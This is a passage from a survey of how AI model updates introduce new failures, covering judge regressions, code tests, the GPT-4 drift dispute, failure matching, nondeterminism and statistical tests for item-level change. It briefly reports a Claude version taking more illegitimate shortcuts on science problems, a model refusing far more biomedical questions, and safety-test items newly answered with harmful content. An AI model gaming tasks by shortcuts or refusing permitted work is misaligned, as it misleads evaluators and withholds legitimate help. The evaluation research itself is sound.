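Updates can also introduce new errors in a model judge's grades. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed and compared the grades with human ones from two public collections. They counted a judgement as a regression if the older version had matched the human grade exactly and the newer one didn't.

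They describe their regression rates as shares of the older model's correct judgements, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy figures. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the share of exact matches fell from about 58% to 37%, or 21 points. If the reported regression rate of 28.0% were a share of the older model's correct judgements, the drop could be at most 16 points. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all judgements, which means the newer model got wrong nearly half of the judgements the older one got right. The last column below shows the same conversion for other updates, using the average accuracy over the two collections.

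| Update | Exact matches, old → new | Regressions, share of all judgements | Regressions, share of earlier correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini** | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B** | 59% → 46% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| **Llama 3 → 3.1** | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| **Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 → 3.5** | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| **Gemini Flash 3.7 → 3.8** | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |

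These results come from a prompt that asks for the grade directly. Yu and colleagues also tried a rubric, in which the model first rates how well the passage answers a list of questions. With the rubric, the switch to GPT-5 Mini broke 11.5% of all judgements instead of 28.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. But for the update from Gemini Flash 2.5 to 3.5, the rubric raised regressions from 4.8% to 11.5%. The number of new failures depends on the prompt as well as the update, so a developer can't look it up in someone else's results.

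To find out why the Gemini Flash judges regressed, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning. With the direct prompt, it attributed 31% of the regressions to giving too much weight to one aspect of the passage. With the rubric, it attributed 18% to a grade that contradicted the sound reasoning before it. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the judges under study.

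The Gemini judges' accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across three runs. This suggests that chance didn't cause the differences in average accuracy, but it doesn't show how many individual grades changed between runs.

### Code that passes its tests but gets worse

ReCatcher is a tool for comparing the Python code that two models write. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) had each model write ten programs per task. The tool ran unit tests on the programs, searched them for errors and poor style, and timed the correct ones.

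When GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of incorrect programs fell by 4 percentage points on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short algorithm problems, but rose by 12 points on BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks rely on outside software libraries. The share of BigCodeBench programs with a missing import or declaration rose by 52 points. A programmer can often fix such an error with one line, but the program still fails its tests.

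Switching from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini improved correctness on both benchmarks, but the smaller model's programs ran measurably slower on 80% of the HumanEval+ tasks. The slowdowns may have been slight. A pass-or-fail report would not show any of them as negative flips.

Abbassi and colleagues report net differences in average failures, not flips, so their figures can't be compared with Sheng and Lu's rates. Their results also show that a model judge can get the direction of a change wrong. In unit tests, the share of incorrect programs was about 2 points lower for a retrained version of CodeLlama than for the original. When GPT-4o mini judged the same programs, the share came out 3 points higher, but it identified only 40% of the incorrect programs.

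### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known report of a model getting worse came in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. This drop, the study's most striking result, turned out to be a change in how the model answered.

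All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study, reports a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On this account, neither version was really checking for factors, and OpenAI had changed the model's usual answer, perhaps by accident during fine-tuning, without making its ability worse.

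Chen and colleagues then revised the study and added 500 composites of their own. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March version got 70% of these composites right, which looks better than guessing, apparently because it could handle easy composites but not hard ones. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half were probably even, while the critics had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

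The June version also didn't follow the instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March, so the test can't show whether it could still reason that way. I think the critics were right that the study didn't demonstrate a lost ability, but the change would still have affected anyone whose software relied on the old behaviour.

The March version was right on 488 of the primes and the June version on 12, so there were at least 476 negative flips, more than half of the 840 numbers the March version had got right. One habit explains practically all of these flips, though their number makes the change look catastrophic. The study's programming test was similar. GPT-4's answers ran and passed as written on 26 of 50 problems in March and 5 in June, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the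 June version solved 35.

Chen and colleagues also measured how many answers change when the same model version is run twice, which most such studies don't do. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% changed for March and 7.0% for June. Chance clearly explains only a small part of the 27%, but 7% is higher than several of the flip rates in Sheng and Lu's table. A 2026 study that adapts the Reliable Change Index gives reasons for collecting repeated answers on every item.

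### Frontier models and safety tests

There are fewer item-level results for the largest models. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 26 physics questions about graphs, with repeated attempts at each. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 84%, and GPT-5 answered 15 questions correctly every time. But on one question accuracy fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs in the answer choices. Twenty-six questions are too few to show much about how often updates bring new failures, but because each question was repeated, this drop is unlikely to be the result of a single unlucky answer.

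Newer versions don't always score higher on average either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compares successive GPT, Gemini and Claude models on the same science problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 and took more illegitimate shortcuts, after several versions in which scores had risen and shortcuts had fallen. The comparison is based on averages, so it doesn't show how many individual results flipped between versions.

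A model update can bring many new failures at once if the new model refuses more often. On the biomedical tests in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 refused far more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. On the questions it answered, its accuracy matched or beat theirs on every benchmark. The paper concludes that Fable 5 had become less willing to answer rather than less capable. That is probably right, though the questions it refused may have been harder than the ones it answered, which would make its accuracy look better than it is.

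Sheng and Lu, Yu and colleagues, and Abbassi and colleagues all tested capability, but Chen and colleagues also included a small safety test of 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, so at least 6 of the 98 questions it had handled safely became new failures. GPT-4 may also have had new failures even though its total fell, because some of the 5 questions it answered in June may not have been among the 21 it answered in March.

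## When are two failures in different runs the same failure?

Most of the counts so far come from matching results item by item. This finds negative flips, but it can't show whether an item that failed in both runs failed for the same reason, or whether 14 negative flips have one cause or 14. To find out, a team has to be able to recognise when the same failure recurs.

Scanner fingerprints can't be applied directly to AI evaluations, because a model's wording varies from run to run, and an agent may make the same mistake after opening different files or calling its tools in a different order. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), which traces failures in multi-agent systems, groups the agents' steps by meaning because equivalent steps can be worded differently. Matching failures is even harder in automated red-teaming, where one model invents attacks on another, because each run may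 contain new attacks with no earlier results to match.

Two failures can usefully be treated as the same if one fix would stop both. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales and save the total in a report. In the baseline run, it works out the total but never tries to save it. In the candidate run, it tries to save the report to a folder it can't access, so the write fails. The report is missing both times, but a reminder to save would fix only the first failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail, treats an omitted save and a failed write as different failures because they need different fixes.

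Reviewers rarely know the fix when they first read a report, so software has to match failures by a key, a value it can compute immediately. As with scanner fingerprints, a key that is too narrow splits one failure into several alerts, and a key that is too broad merges a new failure into an old one.

### 595 crash groups for nine bugs

Fuzz testers have measured both errors. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs to make it crash, and thousands of those inputs may trigger the same bug. Many fuzzers group crashes by a stack hash. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were running, most recent first. The fuzzer computes a short code, the hash, from the first few entries, often three to five, and counts crashes with the same hash as one bug.

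The result depends on how many entries the code covers. Suppose the function "format" damages a piece of text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. Two other parts of the program call "format". The top three entries are "output", "prepare" and "format" whichever part made the call, so the fuzzer correctly counts one bug. If it uses five entries, the code also depends on the caller, and the fuzzer counts the same bug twice. If it uses only two, the code leaves out "format", so the fuzzer groups this bug with any different bug that sends damaged text to "prepare".

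Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, used the one-fix test to check stack hashes. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes compiler-generated names, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They built 812 versions from the program's later history and ran every input on each one to find the code change that stopped each crash. Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs. Stack hashes with three entries divided the inputs into 595 groups, about 66 per bug, and one bug accounted for 362 of those groups.

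Although the hashes often split one bug into many, about 16% of them also matched more than one bug. Only two inputs triggered the bug labelled G, and both of their hashes also matched other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of G. The study covers one program, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

Some fuzzers compute two hashes for each crash. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), the broad "major" hash uses only function names, while the precise "minor" hash adds line numbers and covers the whole stack. An evaluation team could similarly use a broad key to keep the report short and a narrow key to flag unfamiliar failures within known groups. *GPTrace* (2025) compared crash reports using a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.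 It grouped crashes more accurately than earlier stack-trace methods.

### Item and repeat number

The simplest key for matching evaluation results is the item's identifier plus the number of the repeat. inspect-mlflow's *Evaluation Comparison* describes an add-on for UK AISI's Inspect that pairs results by identifier and epoch (Inspect's word for a repeat). The add-on treats the number 17 and the text "17" as the same identifier. It labels each result as regressed, improved, unchanged, new (no result in the baseline run) or missing (no result in the candidate run). It also counts how many results were aligned, missing or new.

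If a team adds 50 attack prompts to the invented suite and runs every item once, the summary will show 1,000 results aligned, none missing and 50 new. Failures among the 50 have no earlier score, so the tool labels them "new" and leaves them out of its list of regressions. A reviewer therefore has to check both the new failures and the regressions. The counts can also help a reviewer spot a mistake. If somebody renames 100 of the original items, the tool will report 100 missing items and 100 extra new ones, and two equal numbers of that size should make a reviewer suspicious.

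This key splits any failure that affects several items. *Taxi* (2026), which groups the steps of agents in production use, describes a revoked credential that caused failures in many unrelated runs. If eight of the 14 negative flips shared such a cause, the reviewer would get eight alerts for one fix. Repeat numbers can also split a failure. If an item fails one of three repeats in each run, on repeat 1 in the first run and repeat 3 in the next, it produces a regression and an improvement although nothing has changed.

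In the sales report example, the same key merges failures. The item fails in both runs, so the tool labels it "unchanged" and the reviewer never sees the failed write.

### Item plus type of failure

Adding the type of failure to the key can separate the two missing reports. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each failed run a signature with three parts: what the test finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general kind of behaviour it was. It groups two failures only when all three parts match. The method is meant to improve an agent's harness, so each group should contain failures that one change to the harness might fix. Two runs that both time out, or both leave a file missing, may need different changes.

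Each failure has to be assigned a type. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, a language model finds the earliest step where the agent clearly went wrong and describes the mistake. People help sort these descriptions into categories with written rules for what belongs in each, and another model call assigns every failure to a category. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends choosing the earliest failure that changed a run's course, and suggests using five to ten classes in total.

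Matching failures by type can make the same failure look like two different ones when more than one type fits. Suppose that in both runs an agent misreads a column, spends the rest of its time trying to make the figures agree, and then times out. If the model that assigns the types labels this "misread data" in the baseline run and "timeout" in the candidate run, an old failure will look new. If a team revises its list of types, the same thing will happen across the whole suite unless the team also reclassifies the old failures.

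Broad types instead merge different failures. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories and, separately, into groups by cause. The 264 failures in the category for incomplete work belonged to 163 of these groups. Some agents had planned an action without taking it, and others had stopped before delivering a file. Suppose an agent stops before delivering a file in the baseline run, then plans an action without taking it on the same item in the candidate run. A key that records only "incomplete" will be the same for both failures, so the new one will be counted as known.

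### Clusters of similar transcripts

A cluster key ignores the item and groups failures whose transcripts suggest the same cause, so the eight failures from one revoked credential could become a single alert. Huang and colleagues build their groups in four steps:

1. A language model explains each failure: what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition, and what would have corrected it.
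2. The software turns each explanation into an embedding and measures how similar every pair is.
3. It links very similar pairs and rejects very different ones. For pairs in between, it asks a language model whether close neighbours have the same cause.
4. It checks each group as a whole. The average similarity inside the group must exceed the similarity between any member and any outside failure by a set margin, or the software splits the group.

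The last step prevents chains, in which failure A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. When the researchers removed it, 505 groups merged into 23, one of which held 650 of the 961 failures. A new kind of failure could easily have gone unnoticed in that group. But a strict margin splits the failures into too many groups. At the highest setting they report, 627 of 665 groups contained only one failure, so a report based on those groups would list almost every failure as new.

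To test accuracy, the researchers withheld a quarter of the failures, assigned them to groups afterwards and asked a model judge whether each one matched its group. The judge agreed 91.8% of the time when the method included its final check and 78.0% when it did not. This measure counts only failures that the method assigned to a group, so a method that splits failures into too many groups can still score well. Two people also judged 30 failures each. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions on average, but each failed to reject 5 of 30 descriptions taken from similar, wrong groups. This error rate of one in six matters because a new failure is most likely to be mistaken for an old one when the two are similar.

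The explanations are also uncertain. To test them, Huang and colleagues built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed details such as the data or file format. Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three such tasks, 48 described an error that never recurred, and only 20 described one that recurred on at least two-thirds of the tasks. Some of the 48 errors may have been real but specific to the original task. Either way, a cause inferred from one transcript is a weak basis for treating a failure in another transcript as the same.

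Clusters can change from run to run because adding the candidate run's failures can move the boundaries between them. A team can avoid this by describing each cluster in the baseline run and checking later failures against the saved descriptions. A failure that matches none of them is worth reviewing early. Huang and colleagues' test on withheld failures resembles this procedure, but they didn't try it on successive versions of one system.

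### Slices of related items

A slice groups test items rather than failures. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that regression tests for language models should pass or fail by slice, with a slice failing only when its score changes by more than a set amount. In ordinary software a single failing test indicates a bug, but a model changes some of its answers with every update, so treating each item as a test would produce too many alerts. Overall accuracy is too coarse to show a developer where to look.

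They asked five versions of GPT-3.5 to label online comments as toxic or not, using four different prompts. Across ten possible updates between these versions, 10.9% of individual predictions were regressions, meaning they went from right to wrong. In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, toxic ones made up 42.5% of the total but 90% of the regressions. Among the toxic discussions, those attacking somebody's code made up 21.6% of the discussions and 33.3% of the regressions. There were only 16 of these, so a few of them could account for the difference.

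Slices reduce the number of alerts, but the same study also supports keeping the item results. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times to see how much the model's answer varied. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer every time, so a reviewer who reran one of these could expect to see the error again.

When slices overlap, one failure can be reported as two. A comment that severely attacks somebody's code belongs to both the severity and code slices, so a change in how the model treats such comments may set off both alerts. In a safety suite, the greater danger is treating different failures as the same one. Suppose that in a slice of 40 harmful requests, the candidate model gives usable instructions for one it used to refuse and refuses one it used to answer. The slice's failure rate stays the same, so no alert appears for the new failure.

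### How CASPER builds and ranks slices

The labels for the GitHub discussions came with the dataset, but many test suites have none. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) built slices automatically for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a coding agent has to fix. From the logs of the baseline run, it computed ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of its turns it spent on testing and how often it returned to the same file. An evolutionary search then started from random divisions of the issues and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones. It favoured slices that differed from each other and whose issues had the same result and similar agent behaviour. This gave 52 or 60 slices of 5 to 19 issues, with each issue in exactly one slice.

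After a change to the system, CASPER runs only one to four issues from each slice. One trained classifier estimates whether the slice has got worse and another whether it has improved, based on the change in the failure rate and the share of the slice that was run. CASPER ranks slices that seem worse first, and orders slices within each class by how much the agent's behaviour has shifted towards or away from the patterns that predict failure.

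Muse and colleagues tested two model changes and two prompt changes. The last three columns show how early the regressed slices appear in the list. A perfect order would score at most about 0.75, because the researchers balanced each test so that half the slices had regressed.

| Change | Issues solved, before → after | Slices with more failures | Random order | CASPER, 1 issue per slice | CASPER, 4 issues per slice |
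|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Devstral Small 2 → Kimi K2 Thinking** | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5** | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| **First prompt change** | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| **Second prompt change** | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

With four issues per slice, CASPER closed roughly half the gap between a random order and a perfect one. But with 52 slices, that means using 208 of the 500 issues, so the reduction is modest. With one issue per slice, CASPER was barely better than a random order for the first model change. Random ranking was the only baseline, and the reported scores come from whichever of CASPER's 12 variants did best on each change, which biases the results in its favor. All the tests involved software issues.

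On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. This is unsurprising because CASPER's search used the pass and fail results, while the clustering methods grouped issues by behaviour alone. But the slices are so uniform that many contain only issues the agent solved in the baseline run, and those slices can only stay the same or get worse. Muse and colleagues count any rise in failures as a regression, so one negative flip is enough, even if it happened by chance. That is close to the item-by-item alerts that Ma and colleagues wanted to replace.

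### Runs that can't be matched item by item

All these keys depend on both runs using the same questions and scoring the answers the same way. If someone rewords a question but keeps its identifier, the software will compare answers to two different questions. Storing a hash of each question's text would catch this, and the reworded question could then count as new.

A change in the scoring instructions or the model judge is easier to correct for, provided the team kept the baseline run's responses. The team can rescore those responses with the new instructions or judge and compare the results with the new run's scores. Rescoring is worth the effort, given the errors that Yu and colleagues found after judge updates.

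Scoring old responses again doesn't help when the tools, the prompt or the token limit has changed, because these affect the responses. An agent that ran out of tokens in the baseline run may pass under a higher limit without being any more capable. The second prompt change in the table replaced commands written as text with explicit tool calls, and the share of issues solved rose by almost 25 percentage points with the same model. A team has to run the old model again under the new settings to learn what a new model contributes.

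When a model generates new tests for each run, the runs usually have no matching items. Bloom, an Anthropic tool, writes scenarios meant to bring out a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy, then has one model hold the conversations and another score them from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that the scenarios and transcripts differ even when two runs start from the same configuration, called a seed, so they compare how often each behaviour scores 7 or higher. These rates also depend on which model holds the conversations. In one test, a model with a deliberately planted quirk scored on average only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 held the conversations, but about 6 points higher with the other conversation models. Meridian Labs tells users of *Petri Bloom*, its later version of the tool, to cite the full seed configuration with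 any result. For single-turn tests, Bloom can also keep the prompts fixed, so that items can be matched across runs.

Searches that adapt to the model are even less comparable. Huang and colleagues found 35 groups of failures in GLM-5 and 6 in its successor, GLM-5.2, but they warn that this is not a matched comparison, since each search followed up on the failures it found. To compare models, they replayed the same five environments on each. Generated tests can also be faulty. In 255 of 1,451 attempts to build one, a reviewing model found that the checker required something that was not in the instructions. A failure on such a test would look new in any report even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

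## How can a real change on one test item be told from chance?

Suppose a model fails an item half the time, both before and after an update. The chance that it passes the item in the baseline run and fails it in the candidate run is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. When this happens, the item is counted as a negative flip even though the update didn't change how often the model fails it. To tell such an item from one that the model fails more often because of the update, testers have to run it several times on each version.

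### Why the same item gives different results

The most familiar cause is random sampling, which affects answers at any temperature above zero. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures. A model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers with different labels. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's majority label 90.3% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

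At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests still changed label over five attempts. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the software takes, and all the later text depends on that choice.

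Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With modified software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do what normally takes 26.

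Changes of this kind are rare for any one token but common over a whole answer. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) checked 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model. No choice changed when they ran the same text alone twice, but 62 (0.19%) changed when they ran it in a batch of 32, all between nearly tied tokens. On school maths problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. They also found that the effect disappeared at certain text lengths, so a team that tests with prompts of only one length may wrongly conclude that its results are repeatable.

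Hardware and batch size can also change results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a short set of competition maths problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit removed the variation on the first set and nearly all of it on the second. The answers that Sheng and Lu collected at temperature zero are therefore repeatable only on the same hardware with the same batches.

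Agents' results vary more, because each step depends on the earlier ones and on outside software. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry rules, timeouts, tool errors and outside services among the causes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software issues. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the issues per attempt. With five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the result would vary between attempts on more than a third of the issues. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. Partial scores can also vary widely. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run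 and 0.10 in another.

### Inconsistent judges

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the worst question reached 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

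A majority vote over repeated trials is more reliable than a single verdict, but high agreement can take many votes. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 votes, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least consistent questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes and reaching 95% took more than 50.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary pass-or-fail suite. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, and both judges came from the same company. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

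A larger study, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), kept the order fixed and still found inconsistent verdicts. It ran four judges at temperature zero, ten times on each comparison. Two verdicts on the same comparison differed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the rate varies this much between judges, a team has to measure its own. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so part of the difference between them may come from how the platform serves each model.

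To separate the judge's variation from the model's, a team can save each response and score it several times. If the verdict on a saved response changes, the judge must have caused the change. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, the label changed on 81 requests, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of those changes to the judge alone. Repeated scoring doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found for essay marking. This bias matters less in a comparison because it usually affects both versions, unless the new model writes in a style the judge favours.

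### Ten reruns of one negative flip

In the invented suite, the team picks one of the 14 negative flips and reruns that item ten times on each model. The old model fails 0 of 10 runs and the new one fails 7 of 10.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models really fail equally often. There were 7 failures in 20 runs. If they had fallen at random, the chance that all 7 would be among the new model's ten runs is

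$$\frac{\binom{10}{7}}{\binom{20}{7}} = \frac{120}{77{,}520} \approx 0.0015$$

An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.003.

The usual limit for p is 0.05, but that is too generous for 14 tests. Even if none of the 14 items had changed, the chance of at least one p below 0.05 could be as high as 51%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0036 (0.05/14). The item's p is just below this limit. With 6 failures instead of 7, p would be 0.011, which is above it.

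Ten reruns can therefore miss large changes. If an update raised an item's failure rate from zero to 70%, the new model would fail at least 7 of its 10 runs only 65% of the time. With 20 reruns of each model, 8 failures against none are enough to tell a real change from chance. A rise from zero to 70% would almost always produce at least 8 failures, but a rise from zero to 30% would do so only 23% of the time.

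For this reason, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The distinction matters most for safety items. If the new model gives a dangerous answer in 3 of 10 runs and the old one in none, p is 0.21. This doesn't show that the update caused the problem, but someone should read the three dangerous answers regardless of the test result.

The comparison must use new runs of both models. The team picked this item because it had passed once and then failed once, so those two results can't also count as evidence. If the old model fails 2 of 10 new runs and the new model fails 7 of 10, p is 0.070. Adding the original pass and failure changes the counts to 2 of 11 and 8 of 11, and p drops to 0.030, below the usual threshold for a single test. The two added results were certain to make the new model look worse, because otherwise the team would not have picked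 the item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns against inspecting several runs and then reporting the best one.

Rerunning only the new model can make chance look like a real decline. If both models fail an item half the time, the new one might fail 5 of 10 reruns, which looks much worse than the old model's single recorded pass. Rerunning both models avoids this mistake, and running them at the same time also guards against changes in the servers or tools. This is possible only while the old model is available. Ayyagari had to abandon a planned comparison of two Gemini versions because the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

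Running each of the 14 flips ten times on each model, 280 runs in all, would cost $1,400 to $4,200 at Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex agent run on a frontier model. Rerunning all 1,000 items this way would cost $100,000 to $300,000. However, a team that reruns only the flips will miss some items that have become worse. If an item's failure rate rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that it passes in the baseline run and fails in the candidate run is only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

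### Zero failures in ten tries

The old model's score of 0 out of 10 doesn't mean that it never fails the item. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

If a model passes all ten runs of a test item, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving none in ten runs.

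A team would need 299 runs without a failure to show that an item's failure rate is below 1%. Few teams can do that many runs for every item in a safety suite. When a rare failure first appears in the candidate run, a few reruns usually can't show whether it is new or already existed.

### The Reliable Change Index

Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes between two visits. Since 1991 many of them have used the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change by the amount that measurement error would typically produce. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to test items, treating each item as a patient and each model version as a visit.

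The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, making 80,000 answers in all. An item's score *p* is the share of the ten answers that were correct. For each model, the typical error in these scores is

$$\text{SEM} = SD(p)\sqrt{1 - r}$$

where *SD(p)* is the spread of scores across items and *r* is their reliability. To estimate *r*, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two groups of five and checked how closely the two sets of scores agreed. The index for an item is then

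$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}$$

A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Churn is the share of items that changed reliably in either direction. The table gives the main results, and its last two rows come from a check described below.

| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen2.5 → 3 |
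|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| **Smallest reliable change in an item's score** | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| **Churn across all 2,000 items** | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| **Items improved / deteriorated** | 321 / 270 | 306 / 254 |
| **Limit from shuffled data, each direction** | 229 | 299 |

In both updates, accuracy rose only slightly because many improvements were offset by almost as many deteriorations. Each model improved in three subjects and got worse in one, which was physics for Llama 3.1 and law for Qwen3.

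For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared these results with single answers at temperature zero. Of the 425 items that had changed reliably, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 items that did change in the single answers, 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. The 25% is a share of those 329 items, although the paper describes it as a share of unchanged items.

### A threshold that is too low

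All of these figures depend on the threshold. For the Llama pair, any change above 0.167 counts as reliable. Scores based on ten answers move in steps of 0.1, so a rise from 5 correct answers to 7 qualifies. Fisher's test gives p = 0.65 for that rise, so chance could easily produce it. If a model has a 50% chance of getting an item right both before and after an update, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two correct answers half the time, and the method would label half of such items as reliably changed. The same is true of the Qwen pair, where the smallest qualifying change is also two answers.

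The threshold is too low for these items because the formula uses one average error for the whole suite. The models always got more than half of the questions right or always got them wrong, and scores on those questions hardly vary, which brings the typical error for Llama 3 down to 0.058. For an item that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of a score based on ten answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.158, nearly three times as large. As *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) explains, the spread of the baseline scores and the reliability of the measure determine the index. Adding several hundred very easy questions to a suite could therefore make the same change on a different question count as "reliable".

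Cacioli reports that calculating the error separately by difficulty flagged even more items, and concludes that the single threshold is cautious. The threshold may be cautious for very easy and very hard items, but it can't be for items near 50%.

The paper checks its results against chance by repeatedly shuffling the data and counting how many items appear to improve or deteriorate. Three of the four observed counts were above the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. The fourth, Qwen's 254 deteriorations, was below its 95th percentile of 299.

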